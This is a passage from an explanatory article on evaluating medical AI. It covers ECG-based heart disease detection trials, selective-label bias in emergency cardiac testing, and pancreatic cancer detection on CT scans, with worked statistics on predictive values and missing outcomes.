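| Patients | 11,573 | 11,068 |
| Newly diagnosed, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Patients flagged | 692 | 664 |
| Flagged patients who had an ultrasound | 343 (49.6%) | 253 (38.1%) |
| Newly diagnosed, flagged patients | 19.5% | 14.5% |

Showing the results produced roughly one more diagnosis for every 200 patients (odds ratio 1.32, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61). Similar shares of patients had an ultrasound, 19.2% in the AI arm and 18.2% in the other. Yao and colleagues also published quickly, in May 2021, about 13 months after the last ECG, whereas MASAI took almost five years from first enrolment to its main result.

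But half of the flagged patients in the AI arm never had the ultrasound, even though it was safe and the clinicians got reminders. As in MASAI, a person decided which flags to check.

In the trial's AI arm, about 135 of the 343 flagged patients who had an ultrasound (39%) were diagnosed with a low ejection fraction, compared with about 96 of 253 (38%) in usual care. The additional scans in the AI arm therefore seem to have found disease about as often as the ones doctors would have ordered anyway. If the other 349 flagged patients in the AI arm had low ejection fractions at the same rate, clinicians missed about 137 cases. The real number could be lower, because clinicians may have had good reasons not to scan some of those patients.

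*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of three randomised trials, gives 19.5% as EAGLE's positive predictive value among patients who had an ultrasound. But 19.5% is the share of all 692 flagged patients who received a diagnosis, so it counts the 349 who had no scan as healthy. Among those who had the scan, the figure was twice as high.

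Sensitivity is harder to estimate. Of the 10,881 patients in the AI arm whom the network did not flag, 1,879 had an ultrasound for other reasons. Thao and colleagues report that 24 of them had an ejection fraction of 40% or less, as did 78 of the flagged patients. Among patients who were scanned, the network therefore caught 78 of 102 cases, or 76%. The Begg and Greenes correction, which assumes that patients without a scan resemble those with one, lowers the estimate to 53%. The true figure is probably higher, because doctors presumably scanned the unflagged patients who worried them most, but the trial can't show how much higher.

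Thao and colleagues needed a diagnosis for every patient to estimate whether the programme was worth its cost. For those without an ultrasound, they used the predictive values from earlier tests of the network. They concluded that the programme costs $27,858 for each additional year of healthy life, which is good value by American standards. Their method is reasonable for planning a budget, but an overseer cannot use the result to test the network, because it assumes the network is as accurate as it was in those earlier tests.

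The other two trials in the meta-analysis also found more disease with AI. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a system on hospital inpatients in Taiwan. Across the three trials, patients in the AI arms were 36% more likely to receive a new diagnosis (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%).

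The third trial, among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria, gave every woman in the AI arm an ultrasound at the start. This makes the comparison of diagnoses between the arms less convincing, since scanning everyone in one arm would find more disease even if the AI were useless. But the design is better for checking the AI, because women the AI cleared were scanned too.

None of this shows that the patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to test this.

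### EchoNext: more conditions and a silent trial run

A system called EchoNext applies the same method to structural heart disease, a wider group of conditions. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* lists them as an ejection fraction of 45% or less, a thickened left ventricle, a weak right ventricle, high pressure in the lung arteries, valve disease and fluid around the heart. The cardiologist Pierre Elias and his colleagues at NewYork-Presbyterian and Columbia University trained it on pairs of ECGs and ultrasounds from 230,000 patients and published the results in Nature in 2025.

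In a comparison with EchoNext, 13 cardiologists completed a total of 3,200 ECG reviews. EchoNext scored 77%, while the cardiologists scored 64% without help and 69% when they could see the system's output. The hospital describes these figures as the share of heart problems identified, but Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* calls them accuracy, which would also count healthy hearts correctly recognised.

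Elias says that medical students learn that "you can't detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram". The cardiologists' 64% accuracy may have come partly from visible signs, such as thickened muscle, and partly from guessing. EchoNext had beaten them by 13 points, and seeing its output raised their accuracy by only five. Radiologists reading prostate scans also made only partial use of AI results. An overseer who relied on the cardiologists to correct EchoNext would have got less accurate answers than EchoNext gave alone.

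The researchers then ran EchoNext for eight months on nearly 85,000 patients who were having an ECG and had never had a heart ultrasound. It flagged 9% of them, more than 7,500 people. Their doctors did not know the system was running, so its flags could not influence who got an ultrasound. Within a year, 55% of the flagged patients had their first ultrasound, and nearly three-quarters of those had structural heart disease, twice the usual rate for a first ultrasound.

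This positive predictive value is much higher than EAGLE's 39%, but the two aren't directly comparable. Any of several conditions counts as a success for EchoNext, so the base rate is higher, and the patients had a year rather than 90 days to receive a diagnosis.

The hospital estimates that scanning the other flagged patients might have revealed about 2,000 more cases, though its rounded figures would give about 2,500. Both estimates are based on the assumption that the patients doctors did not send for a scan were as likely to be ill as those they sent. A small prospective pilot offers some support, since Medical Dialogues reports that 73% of the pilot's high-risk participants had unrecognised disease.

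The US Food and Drug Administration cleared EchoNext in 2026. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* also describes a 45-year-old man who came to an emergency department with shortness of breath. Doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home. EchoNext had flagged his ECG as part of a trial called SAGE, and the resulting ultrasound showed advanced heart muscle disease. He had a heart transplant six months later.

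Nobody ran this check on the red square in Bergen. Here, a flag that the doctors had no other reason to act on led to a second test while the result could still affect the patient's care. But this is a single case, and both Elias and the hospital have a financial interest, since he founded a company to develop EchoNext and the hospital helped to fund it. SAGE, which tests whether the system improves diagnosis and care in emergency departments, has not yet reported overall results.

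### Patients whom nobody sent for a scan

Researchers could assemble so many labels cheaply because hospitals had already paid for the ultrasounds in their archives. But only patients whom doctors referred for an ultrasound have one, a problem known as selective labels. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* notes that access, cost and referral patterns all affect who gets one.

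According to *Prediction of normal echocardiograms from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning* (2026), more than 40% of first outpatient scans show nothing significant, but even those patients had usually given a doctor some reason to order a scan. A screening programme would mostly examine people who had not. The archives contain little evidence of how well a system works on such people, and adding more pairs from the same source would not fix this.

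An overseer could fill the gap by scanning a random sample of patients whom the system had cleared. Thao and colleagues put the cost of an ultrasound at $1,801. If 1.3% of the unflagged patients had an ejection fraction of 40% or less, as among those scanned in EAGLE, finding one missed case would take about 78 scans and cost $141,000. Finding 17, the number of cancers that MRI missed in PROMIS, would take about 1,330 scans and cost $2.4 million. The cost would be higher if the condition were rarer among people whom doctors had not sent for a scan. The objection to a random audit here is mainly financial, because an ultrasound would not cause sepsis or require an anaesthetic.

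A simpler scan could reduce the cost. In *Integrating AI-ECG and Point-of-Care Cardiac Ultrasound for Screening Structural Heart Disease*, Mayo researchers offered a bedside ultrasound to randomly selected outpatients who had come for an ECG. A novice operated the scanner and an expert reviewed the images. Patients could refuse, but the offer did not depend on a doctor suspecting heart disease.

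## Heart attacks in the emergency room: outcomes known only for the tested

Doctors can safely offer an ultrasound scan to almost anyone with a suspicious electrocardiogram, but the test for a blocked coronary artery, one of the vessels that feed the heart muscle, is too risky for that. In this test, called cardiac catheterisation, a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for a blockage by X-ray. The cardiologist can open a blockage in the same procedure with a stent, a small metal tube. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) puts the cost at tens of thousands of dollars and lists kidney failure, arterial damage and stroke among the risks.

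Doctors therefore reserve catheterisation for patients they already suspect of having a blockage. At the large American hospital that Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied, doctors tested for one after only 2.9% of emergency visits. They used either catheterisation or a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion and must be followed by catheterisation if the result is positive. About one in seven of the tested patients went on to have a blockage treated.

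An AI system trained on test results learns only about the patients who were tested, but a hospital would want to use it on everyone who arrives with chest pain or nausea.

### Outcomes that depend on a decision

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) described this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their main example. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases him. Anyone testing whether an algorithm would decide better than the judge therefore has outcomes only for the defendants the judge released.

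This would be manageable if judges and doctors had the same information as the algorithm, but they usually have more. In an emergency room, the algorithm may have the patient's ECG and medical record, while the doctor also sees how she looks and hears her describe the pain. Doctors use these observations to decide whom to test, so of two patients with the same record, the one they tested was probably sicker than the one they sent home. The Begg and Greenes correction doesn't account for this difference because it assumes that doctors decide from the record alone.

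Mullainathan and Obermeyer show how large the resulting error can be. Their model estimated each patient's risk of a blockage from 16,405 recorded items, such as past diagnoses and laboratory results. It did not use the ECG, because many patients had none on file. The data they held back for checking contained 266 positive tests. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied another 2,738 positives among untested high-risk patients, which the researchers consider implausibly many.

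They then added the ECG for patients who had one. The predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients, and for all of the untested patients at highest risk. The doctors had seen these traces and had been right to find them reassuring. Adding the ECG corrects only that part of the model's error, because no database records everything a doctor notices.

The same difficulty arises in predicting whether patients with severe brain injuries will recover, because when doctors withdraw treatment, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) warns that the usual statistical corrections are hard to justify in these cases, since unmeasured bedside factors may influence the decision to withdraw treatment.

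### Scores that ran backwards

Selective labels can hide a model's failure on untested patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports models that ranked tested patients well but ranked untested patients in roughly the wrong order.

The researchers started with three networks that others had trained on large collections of ECGs. They trained each network further to predict which catheterised patients would have a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, using data from emergency visits to an urban teaching hospital. The data included 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation, and 796 of these were followed by one of the two treatments. Another 65,854 visits led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

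Nobody knows which of the untested patients had a blockage. An untreated blockage can cause major adverse cardiac events, including death and new damage to the heart muscle, so Schubert and colleagues counted those events within 30 days.

They report accuracy as AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the prostate studies. Among all pairs of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, it is the share in which the model gives the higher score to the patient who had it. Below 0.5, the model more often gives the higher score to the patient who did not, so a high score suggests lower risk.

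| Model | Treated blockage, catheterised patients | Cardiac event, untested patients | Death, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.442 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.387 |

With ECGFlow, the patient who went on to have a cardiac event had the lower score in about 62% of pairs. The 95% confidence intervals for cardiac events are below 0.5 for all three models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A hospital that checked these models only against its catheterisation results would have approved of them. If it had then used the scores to decide which of the remaining patients to call back, it would have found fewer of the patients who went on to have a cardiac event than by choosing at random.

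### How a normal trace comes to signal disease

Schubert and colleagues attribute the problem to diseases that the ECG does not show. Some heart attacks change the ECG in a characteristic way. But in unstable angina, the heart muscle is short of blood without detectable cell death, and the ECG can look normal.

Doctors mostly catheterise patients with normal-looking traces only when something else is worrying, such as symptoms or a blood test, and those patients often do have a blockage. They catheterise patients with abnormal traces because of the trace, and many of those patients turn out to be healthy. Among tested patients, then, disease can be more common in those with normal traces than in those with abnormal ones, and a model trained only on the traces and test results will learn to treat a normal trace as a bad sign.

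Among untested patients, a normal trace really is reassuring, because doctors have already picked out most of those with worrying symptoms.

The researchers simulated this. In the main simulation, 32% of patients have a disease that never shows on the trace. Among the others, the share with a visible disease rises from 5% at the most normal traces to 35% at the most abnormal. Doctors observe a warning sign that is missing from the model's data. The sign is present in 90% of patients with the invisible disease and 10% of the rest. Doctors test 90% of patients who have the sign. Among patients without it, they test 5% of those with the most normal traces and 90% of those with the most abnormal. These settings give the following numbers for 1,000 patients at each extreme.

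| | Most normal trace | Most abnormal trace |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with invisible disease | 318 | 318 |
| Patients with visible disease | 34 | 239 |
| Patients tested | 351 | 900 |
| Share of tested patients with disease | 75% | 56% |
| Share of untested patients with disease | 14% | 56% |

The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. For patients with a given trace, let π be the share with the invisible disease, *a* the chance that doctors test someone who has it and *b* the chance that they test someone who does not. Then the odds of invisible disease are:

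among tested patients: π/(1 − π) × *a*/*b*

among untested patients: π/(1 − π) × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)

For the most normal traces in the simulation, *a* is 0.815 and *b* is 0.135. The odds are therefore six times as high among tested patients as in the whole group, and just over a fifth as high among untested patients. For the most abnormal traces, *a* and *b* are both 0.9, so the odds are the same whether or not patients were tested.

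Across the full range of traces, a model that had learned the tested patients' risks perfectly scored an AUROC of only 0.38 among the untested. More results from tested patients would not help, because the model has already learned their risks perfectly. The reversal requires both invisible disease and selective testing. It disappeared when Schubert and colleagues had the simulated doctors test at random. With fully selective testing, it appeared only once invisible disease made up 35% to 40% of all cases.

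A common remedy is to give extra weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. In the simulation, the AUROC was 0.378 with or without weights based on the trace alone. These weights were the same for all tested patients with the same trace, so 75% of those with the most normal traces still had the disease after weighting.

Weights that also used the doctors' warning sign raised the AUROC to 0.638. Among patients with the most normal traces, about 32 had been tested without showing the sign, and the weighting used them to represent about 613 untested patients who also lacked it. But this method requires knowing what prompted each test, which hospitals seldom record in full.

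The problem in the simulation can affect claims of superhuman perception in general. Suppose a developer uses catheterisation results to support a claim that a model detects unstable angina from traces that cardiologists call normal. The model might have found a real electrical sign, or it might have learned that doctors catheterise people with normal traces only when there is another good reason to. We can't tell which from its accuracy among catheterised patients.

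Schubert and colleagues suggest that mammography could have the same problem. Invasive lobular cancer may be invisible on a mammogram and be detected through another scan or a physical finding. A model trained on biopsied women would then learn from some normal-looking mammograms that are labeled as cancer because of evidence outside the image.

### Training on disease that the trace shows

One solution is to train the model only on kinds of heart attack that appear on the ECG. In the simulation, this raised the AUROC to 0.638, as much as the ideal weights did, and it did not require knowing why doctors had tested each patient.

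To try it on real patients, Schubert and colleagues used records from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where 18,909 people had X-ray imaging of their coronary arteries and doctors had recorded the type of heart attack. They trained a separate model for each type and applied these models to the untested emergency patients from the other hospital.

| What the model learned to detect | AUROC for that condition, Chongqing | AUROC for cardiac events, untested patients |
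|---|---|---|
| Attack with a fully or almost fully blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.709 |
| Attack with the classic ECG change (STEMI) | 0.908 | 0.693 |
| Attack without that change (NSTEMI) | 0.737 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.310 |
| STEMI, NSTEMI or unstable angina | 0.648 | 0.517 |

When the researchers split the untested patients into tenths by the blocked-artery model's score, the share with a cardiac event rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth to 30.5% in the highest. With the unstable angina model, the share fell from 34.3% to 5.7%. With the combined model for all three conditions, events were most common among patients with the lowest and the highest scores, so the model was nearly useless overall. Unstable angina accounted for 70% of the cases used to train the combined model.

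The unstable angina result is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it looks. In the Chongqing data, a patient with a full heart attack usually counted as not having unstable angina, so the labels themselves would have trained the model to give low scores to traces with signs of a heart attack. Among the emergency patients who had catheterisation, the model also tended to score those with cardiac events lower than those without (AUROC 0.402), which selective testing cannot fully explain. Nor does the mechanism easily explain why the NSTEMI model did almost as well as the STEMI model, since NSTEMIs, like unstable angina, can occur with a normal trace.

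Choosing a disease that is visible on an ECG is still sensible advice for someone building a product today. It is less useful to an overseer, because someone has to decide in advance what an ECG can show. Medical students learn that an ECG cannot reveal structural heart disease, and developers who followed that rule would never have trained EchoNext.

### Most cardiac events are not missed blockages

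The figures for untested patients also depend on how reliably cardiac events indicate blockages. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that they are an imperfect indicator, since some missed blockages cause no event within 30 days and some events have other causes.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's own counts suggest that most cardiac events after untested visits had causes other than a missed blockage. Such events followed 8,362 of the untested visits, while doctors found and treated blockages after 796 of the visits that led to catheterisation. If every event came from a missed blockage, the hospital would have missed more than ten for each one it treated. But according to Mullainathan and Obermeyer, emergency departments missed between 2% and 11% of blockages even before testing became widespread. At the higher rate, a hospital that found 796 would have missed about 100.

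The backward scores could therefore arise even if the model works as intended. A patient with advanced heart failure may have a very abnormal trace, no artery worth opening and a high chance of dying within a month. A model trained to predict stents would be right to give her a low score, but her death would count against it. The results for deaths and for events confirmed by a blood test do not rule out this explanation, because both outcomes can have causes other than a blockage.

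The simulation shows that selective testing can reverse a model's ranking. The hospital data are consistent with that but cannot show how much of the reversal would remain if someone could count only missed blockages. Still, the models' good results among catheterised patients were clearly a poor guide to how they would rank everyone else.

### Following the patients who went home

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also used cardiac events, but they took more care to rule out other explanations. Their sample of 246,265 emergency visits excluded patients aged 80 or over and those with a poor prognosis, such as people with advanced cancer. Among the untested, they also excluded anyone whose doctors had recorded heart damage, because those doctors may have recognised a blockage and decided not to treat it. Of the remaining untested group, 1.1% had a cardiac event within 30 days.

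They used their model to pick out groups of patients and then checked what had happened to those patients, rather than assuming the model was right when it disagreed with a doctor. Under clinical guidelines, doctors should consider testing when the 30-day risk reaches 2%. In the group that the model rated riskiest, 15.6% of untested patients had an event and 3.3% died. That group held only 0.15% of untested patients, but event rates were above the threshold in the top four of the ten risk groups, which together held 6.9% of untested patients.

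Doctors might still have had good reasons not to test these patients, who may have been too frail for the procedure. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at high-risk patients who had not even had an ECG, which doctors give to anyone they suspect of heart trouble, frail or not. Doctors seem not to have considered heart trouble at all in these cases, yet the patients' event rate was 4.3%, lower than for high-risk untested patients in general but still twice the threshold.

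The hospital was also testing many people who did not need it. Among tested patients, testing the fifth with the lowest predicted risk cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved, compared with $46,000 for the highest-risk fifth. This was easier to check because those patients had test results.

Events among untested patients show that those patients were at risk, but not that a test would have helped them. To study whether testing helped, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used differences between shifts. Some triage teams, the staff who first assess arriving patients, sent more people for testing than others. Which team a patient met depended on when she arrived, and after adjusting for the hour, day and season, the researchers treated the assignment as close to random.

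Patients in general did no better on shifts with more testing. But among the 20% with the highest predicted risk, the one-year death rate was about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third, lower on the shifts with the most testing than on those with the least.

The direction of that effect is more believable than its size, which is suspiciously large. In the researchers' example, a high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of being tested on the highest-testing tenth of shifts and 16.8% on the lowest. If other times were similar, about three more tests per hundred patients were associated with two or three fewer deaths, so nearly every additional test would have had to save a life. Chance may have inflated the estimate, or the teams that tested more may also have given high-risk patients better care in other ways.

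Unlike the ECG models, this model ranked untested patients in the right order. One likely reason is that its inputs included the patient's main symptom and medical history, so it had more of the information that had prompted doctors to test. The researchers also trained it using information about cardiac events among untested patients.

### Comparing doctors who test more with doctors who test less

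Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a related method, called contraction, that uses differences between decision makers. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 similar patients, assigned by chance. Dr A tests 200 of them and Dr B tests 100. An algorithm ranks Dr A's 200 tested patients by risk and drops the 100 it considers safest. If 30 of the remaining 100 patients have blockages, compared with 20 of Dr B's 100, the algorithm has chosen better than Dr B. Every patient in the comparison has a test result, so nobody has to guess at missing results.

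The method works only if patients reach doctors more or less by chance, and it cannot show outcomes for patients whom even the doctor who tests most would leave untested. In this example, those are the 800 patients Dr A did not test. A doctor who tested everyone would remove that limit, as PROMIS did by giving every man a biopsy. At Mullainathan and Obermeyer's hospital, doctors tested only 32.3% of the highest-risk patients even in the quarter of shifts with the highest testing rates.

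Researchers who use such differences to estimate the benefit of additional tests, as in the comparison of shifts, usually also assume that a more lenient doctor would test everyone a stricter doctor would. A working paper, *multi margin selection in leniency designs*, objects that decision makers may attend to different things. One judge may care most about the charge and another about the defendant's record, so two judges with the same release rate can release quite different people. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* adds that judges differ in how they interpret evidence. Doctors presumably differ both in what they attend to and in how they interpret it.

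### When every expert makes the same choice

Doctors never test some kinds of patient. Weighting cannot represent these patients, because there are no tested patients like them to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose trusting the doctors' judgment in such cases. If nearly all doctors would decline to test a certain kind of patient, the method labels those patients healthy and adds them to the training data.

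One test of this method used calls to a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. Reports with less than a 5% predicted chance of investigation were labeled low-risk. Adding these labels made little difference to overall accuracy, because staff dismissed few reports consistently enough to put them below 5%.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the recorded outcomes alone cannot rule this out.

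Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors seem to make the same mistake. A simple model with 49 variables best predicted whom doctors tested, but predicting who had a blockage took 224 variables. Doctors also gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. If they overlook the same patients for the same reasons, an algorithm trained with those patients labelled healthy would learn to overlook them too.

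The assumption is even worse for judging superhuman perception. An AI system that correctly detected disease in traces all cardiologists consider normal would be marked wrong each time, because the experts' agreement would replace the outcome check in the very cases where the overseer needed one.

Other ways of filling in missing outcomes involve choices that can matter just as much. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compared five methods of assigning outcomes to defendants whom judges had detained. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of model did.

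### Reporting a range

A more cautious approach is to report the full range of answers that the missing outcomes allow. At Mullainathan and Obermeyer's hospital, doctors tested patients in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to treatment, so about 0.4% of all visits involved a confirmed blockage. Without any assumption about the untested visits, the true share could be anywhere from 0.4% to 97.5%.

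If we assume that blockages are no more common among untested patients than tested ones, which is reasonable because doctors do better than chance at choosing whom to test, the upper limit falls to 14.6%. The range is still far too wide to show how many cases an AI system misses, but it accurately reflects how little the test results establish. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes work that uses differences between decision makers to calculate such ranges for a model's accuracy.

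A wide range may be enough for some decisions. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study how to judge whether an algorithm balances accuracy and fairness well when many outcomes are missing. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they can sometimes construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. A regulator could then reject the existing algorithm without knowing its true accuracy. To get a single figure, Liu and colleagues have to assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with known outcomes resemble those without. That assumption is doubtful in an emergency room, where doctors may decide whom to test using unrecorded information from the bedside.

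### Choosing some patients by lot

Testing patients at random avoids these assumptions, because what the doctor noticed no longer determines who gets the test. The chance of being tested can differ between patients, as long as the hospital sets and records it. The weights that worked in Schubert and colleagues' simulation depended on knowing each patient's chance of being tested, which the hospital would know because it set those chances.

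If 1% of untested patients had a blockage, finding 17 such patients would take about 1,700 catheterisations. At $20,000 each, a cautious reading of "tens of thousands", these would cost $34 million, compared with $2.4 million for the equivalent ultrasound audit of weak hearts. Nearly all of the patients would face the risks of the procedure without benefiting from it.

A smaller trial could test a random sample of only those patients whom the model rates as high-risk but doctors would send home. If 8% of them had a blockage, which is close to the event rate in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's top two risk groups, finding 17 cases would take about 210 tests. The trial would measure how often the model is right when it disagrees with doctors in this way, but not how many blockages both miss.

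Hospitals could also leave the decision to doctors and randomise which doctors see the model's flags, as EAGLE did. Testing rates would then differ because of the random assignment, so researchers would no longer have to assume that patients on different shifts are alike. But half of the flagged patients in EAGLE never had an ultrasound, and doctors would probably be even more reluctant to order a catheterisation for someone who seemed well.

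## Pancreatic cancer on scans that were read as normal

The Bergen study of breast scans avoided a long wait by running a model on old images whose outcomes were already on record. Researchers have done the same for pancreatic cancer. They take scans that radiologists reported as normal from patients who later developed the disease, and check whether a model flags those scans. Unlike the Bergen study, they also include scans from people who stayed well, so that they can count false alarms.

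The method suits pancreatic cancer because doctors usually find it late. FOX 9's *AI detects pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier, Mayo study shows* reports that in more than 85% of patients the cancer has spread by the time of diagnosis, and fewer than 15% survive five years. Some of these patients were scanned for another complaint in the years before diagnosis, using computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays.

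### The Mayo Clinic's old scans

In April 2026, Mayo Clinic researchers published a study in the journal Gut of REDMOD, a model that outlines the pancreas on a CT scan and measures hundreds of features of its texture and structure. According to BMJ Group's *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers*, the study used scans from 219 patients that radiologists had read as normal, but the patients later developed pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common form of pancreatic cancer. The scan came 3 to 12 months before diagnosis for 87 of them, 12 to 24 months before for 76, and more than 24 months before for 56. The comparison group was 1,243 patients, matched by age, sex and scan date, who had not developed the disease up to three years later.

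According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT more than a year before diagnosis*, the AI model REDMOD had a sensitivity of 73.0%, a specificity of 81.1% and an AUC of 0.82 in an independent test set. The median time from scan to diagnosis was 475 days. Two abdominal radiologists who did not know the outcomes had a sensitivity of 38.9%. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the model detected 68% of the cancers and the radiologists 23%, but these figures come from few patients.

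The comparison is not quite even, because the radiologists had higher specificity in some of the analyses, and a reader or system that accepts more false alarms will catch more cancers. PI-CAI dealt with this by matching its system's sensitivity to the radiologists' before counting false alarms.

Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, says that the relevant information lies "below the threshold of human visual perception". The researchers chose cancers that show no mass even when an expert re-examines the scan, but the two radiologists still picked out 39% of them. Either they also flagged many healthy people and got some of the cancers right by luck, or they noticed something other than a mass, such as a widened duct. The AI's remaining advantage over the radiologists may still reflect superhuman perception, but some of the cancers in the study were detectable by people.

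Like the network that read electrocardiograms, REDMOD might be detecting risk rather than existing disease. It gave the same result for 90% to 92% of patients scanned again some months later, which BMJ Group presents as a sign of reliability. But a lasting feature of the patient, such as damage from long-standing inflammation, would also produce consistent results. Age may contribute too, because the pancreas tends to become fattier with age. Despite the matching, the future cancer patients were 69 on average and the comparison group 64.

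*Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection*, a review, describes an earlier model that reached an AUC of 0.98 on scans from 265 controls and 155 people later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. REDMOD's AUC of 0.82 is lower, but it comes from a larger and more varied collection and is probably closer to what a hospital could expect.

### PANDA: tumours that show up with dye

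Radiologists normally look for pancreatic tumours on CT scans taken after an injection of contrast dye, because without the dye a tumour and the tissue around it are almost the same shade of grey. In *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (2023), Cao, Xia and colleagues trained a system called PANDA to find tumours on scans without dye, which are cheaper and more common.

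The data came from 3,208 patients at a specialist centre in Shanghai. Pathologists had confirmed the tumours after surgery, and the healthy patients had two years of follow-up. A radiologist outlined each tumour on a scan taken with dye, and software transferred the outline to the same patient's scan taken without it. As with the heart models trained on ultrasound, the labels came from a more informative test than the one the system would use.

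On 291 test scans without dye, PANDA identified 92.6% of the ductal adenocarcinomas, while 33 radiologists identified 58.5% on average. The radiologists identified 79.0% when they could see PANDA's output. PANDA also detected 13 percentage points more of these cancers than 15 pancreas specialists who had the scans with dye.

Chest scans often cut off part of the pancreas. When the tumour lay outside the scanned area, PANDA still flagged 75% of the patients with ductal adenocarcinoma, helped by indirect signs such as a widened duct. These flags were correct, although nobody could have confirmed them by finding the tumour in the image.

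Most of these tests used patients whose tumours doctors had already found. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon quoted in the New York Times, says some of those tumours should have been "super obvious" to well-trained radiologists. Cao and colleagues therefore also ran PANDA on the stored scans of 20,530 consecutive patients. Among the first 16,420, it identified 42 of 44 ductal adenocarcinomas and raised about 33 false alarms for that cancer, giving a positive predictive value of 56%.

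The study's abstract gives a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 99.9% for finding any pancreatic lesion in the 20,530 patients, but these figures appear to come from only the last 4,110. The developers tested an upgraded version on those patients after retraining it on earlier false alarms. In the first 16,420 patients, sensitivity was 84.6% and specificity was 99.0%. The 99.9% also leaves out alarms caused by other diseases in or near the pancreas.

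### Why 99% specificity is not enough

The positive predictive value of 56% depends on how common the cancer was among these patients. About 27 in every 10,000 had ductal adenocarcinoma, about 20 times the rate Cao and colleagues give for adults in general (1.3 in 10,000). At that lower rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the value would be about 6%.

If *b* is the base rate, the relationship is:

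positive predictive value = sensitivity × *b* / [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)]

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 100,000 scans, 30 of them from people with pancreatic cancer. These numbers are invented but realistic. The model detects 24 of the 30, a sensitivity of 80%.

| Specificity | Cancers flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 24 | 18,994 | 0.1% |
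| 99% | 24 | 1,000 | 2.3% |
| 99.9% | 24 | 100 | 19% |

At 99% specificity, the hospital would have about 42 false alarms for each cancer detected. Reducing false alarms would help far more than finding the missed cancers, since detecting all 30 would raise the positive predictive value only from 2.3% to 2.9%.

The first row has roughly REDMOD's specificity, so it would not be sensible to use that model on everyone who has a scan. About 15% of the patients in the Mayo paper's collection developed cancer, although its title refers to a "low-prevalence setting". Goenka proposes using REDMOD on people at higher risk, such as those with newly diagnosed diabetes and other warning signs. If 3% of such a group had early cancer, about one flag in nine would be correct. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, recommends reporting a model's performance at the base rate of the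 group it will be used on. It also cites an analysis in which models that predict pancreatic cancer from health records had positive predictive values below 1% in the general population.

Small studies cannot distinguish the last two rows of the table. PANDA raised no false alarms among the 116 healthy people in its first test, and Cao and colleagues report a specificity of 100% with a confidence interval of "100–100%". But a system with a true specificity of 97% would sometimes raise no false alarms among 116 healthy people, and it would raise 3,000 in the hospital above.

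The US Preventive Services Task Force advises against pancreatic cancer screening for adults who have no symptoms or known high risk, according to the commentary *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer*. False alarms are one reason for this advice.

### PANDA in a hospital in Ningbo

In November 2024, doctors at the Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University, in eastern China, began using PANDA in a clinical trial to check scans that other doctors had ordered for other reasons. Wang reported the results for the New York Times in early 2026, in *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*. 夏 (2026) gives a later count in a Hangzhou newspaper article, *AI医生的“全科时代”来了*.

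| | Early 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans analysed | Over 180,000 | Over 240,000 |
| Alerts | About 1,400 | Not reported |
| Patients needing follow-up | About 300 | Not reported |
| Pancreatic cancers | About two dozen | 84 |
| Early-stage cancers | 14 | 43 |

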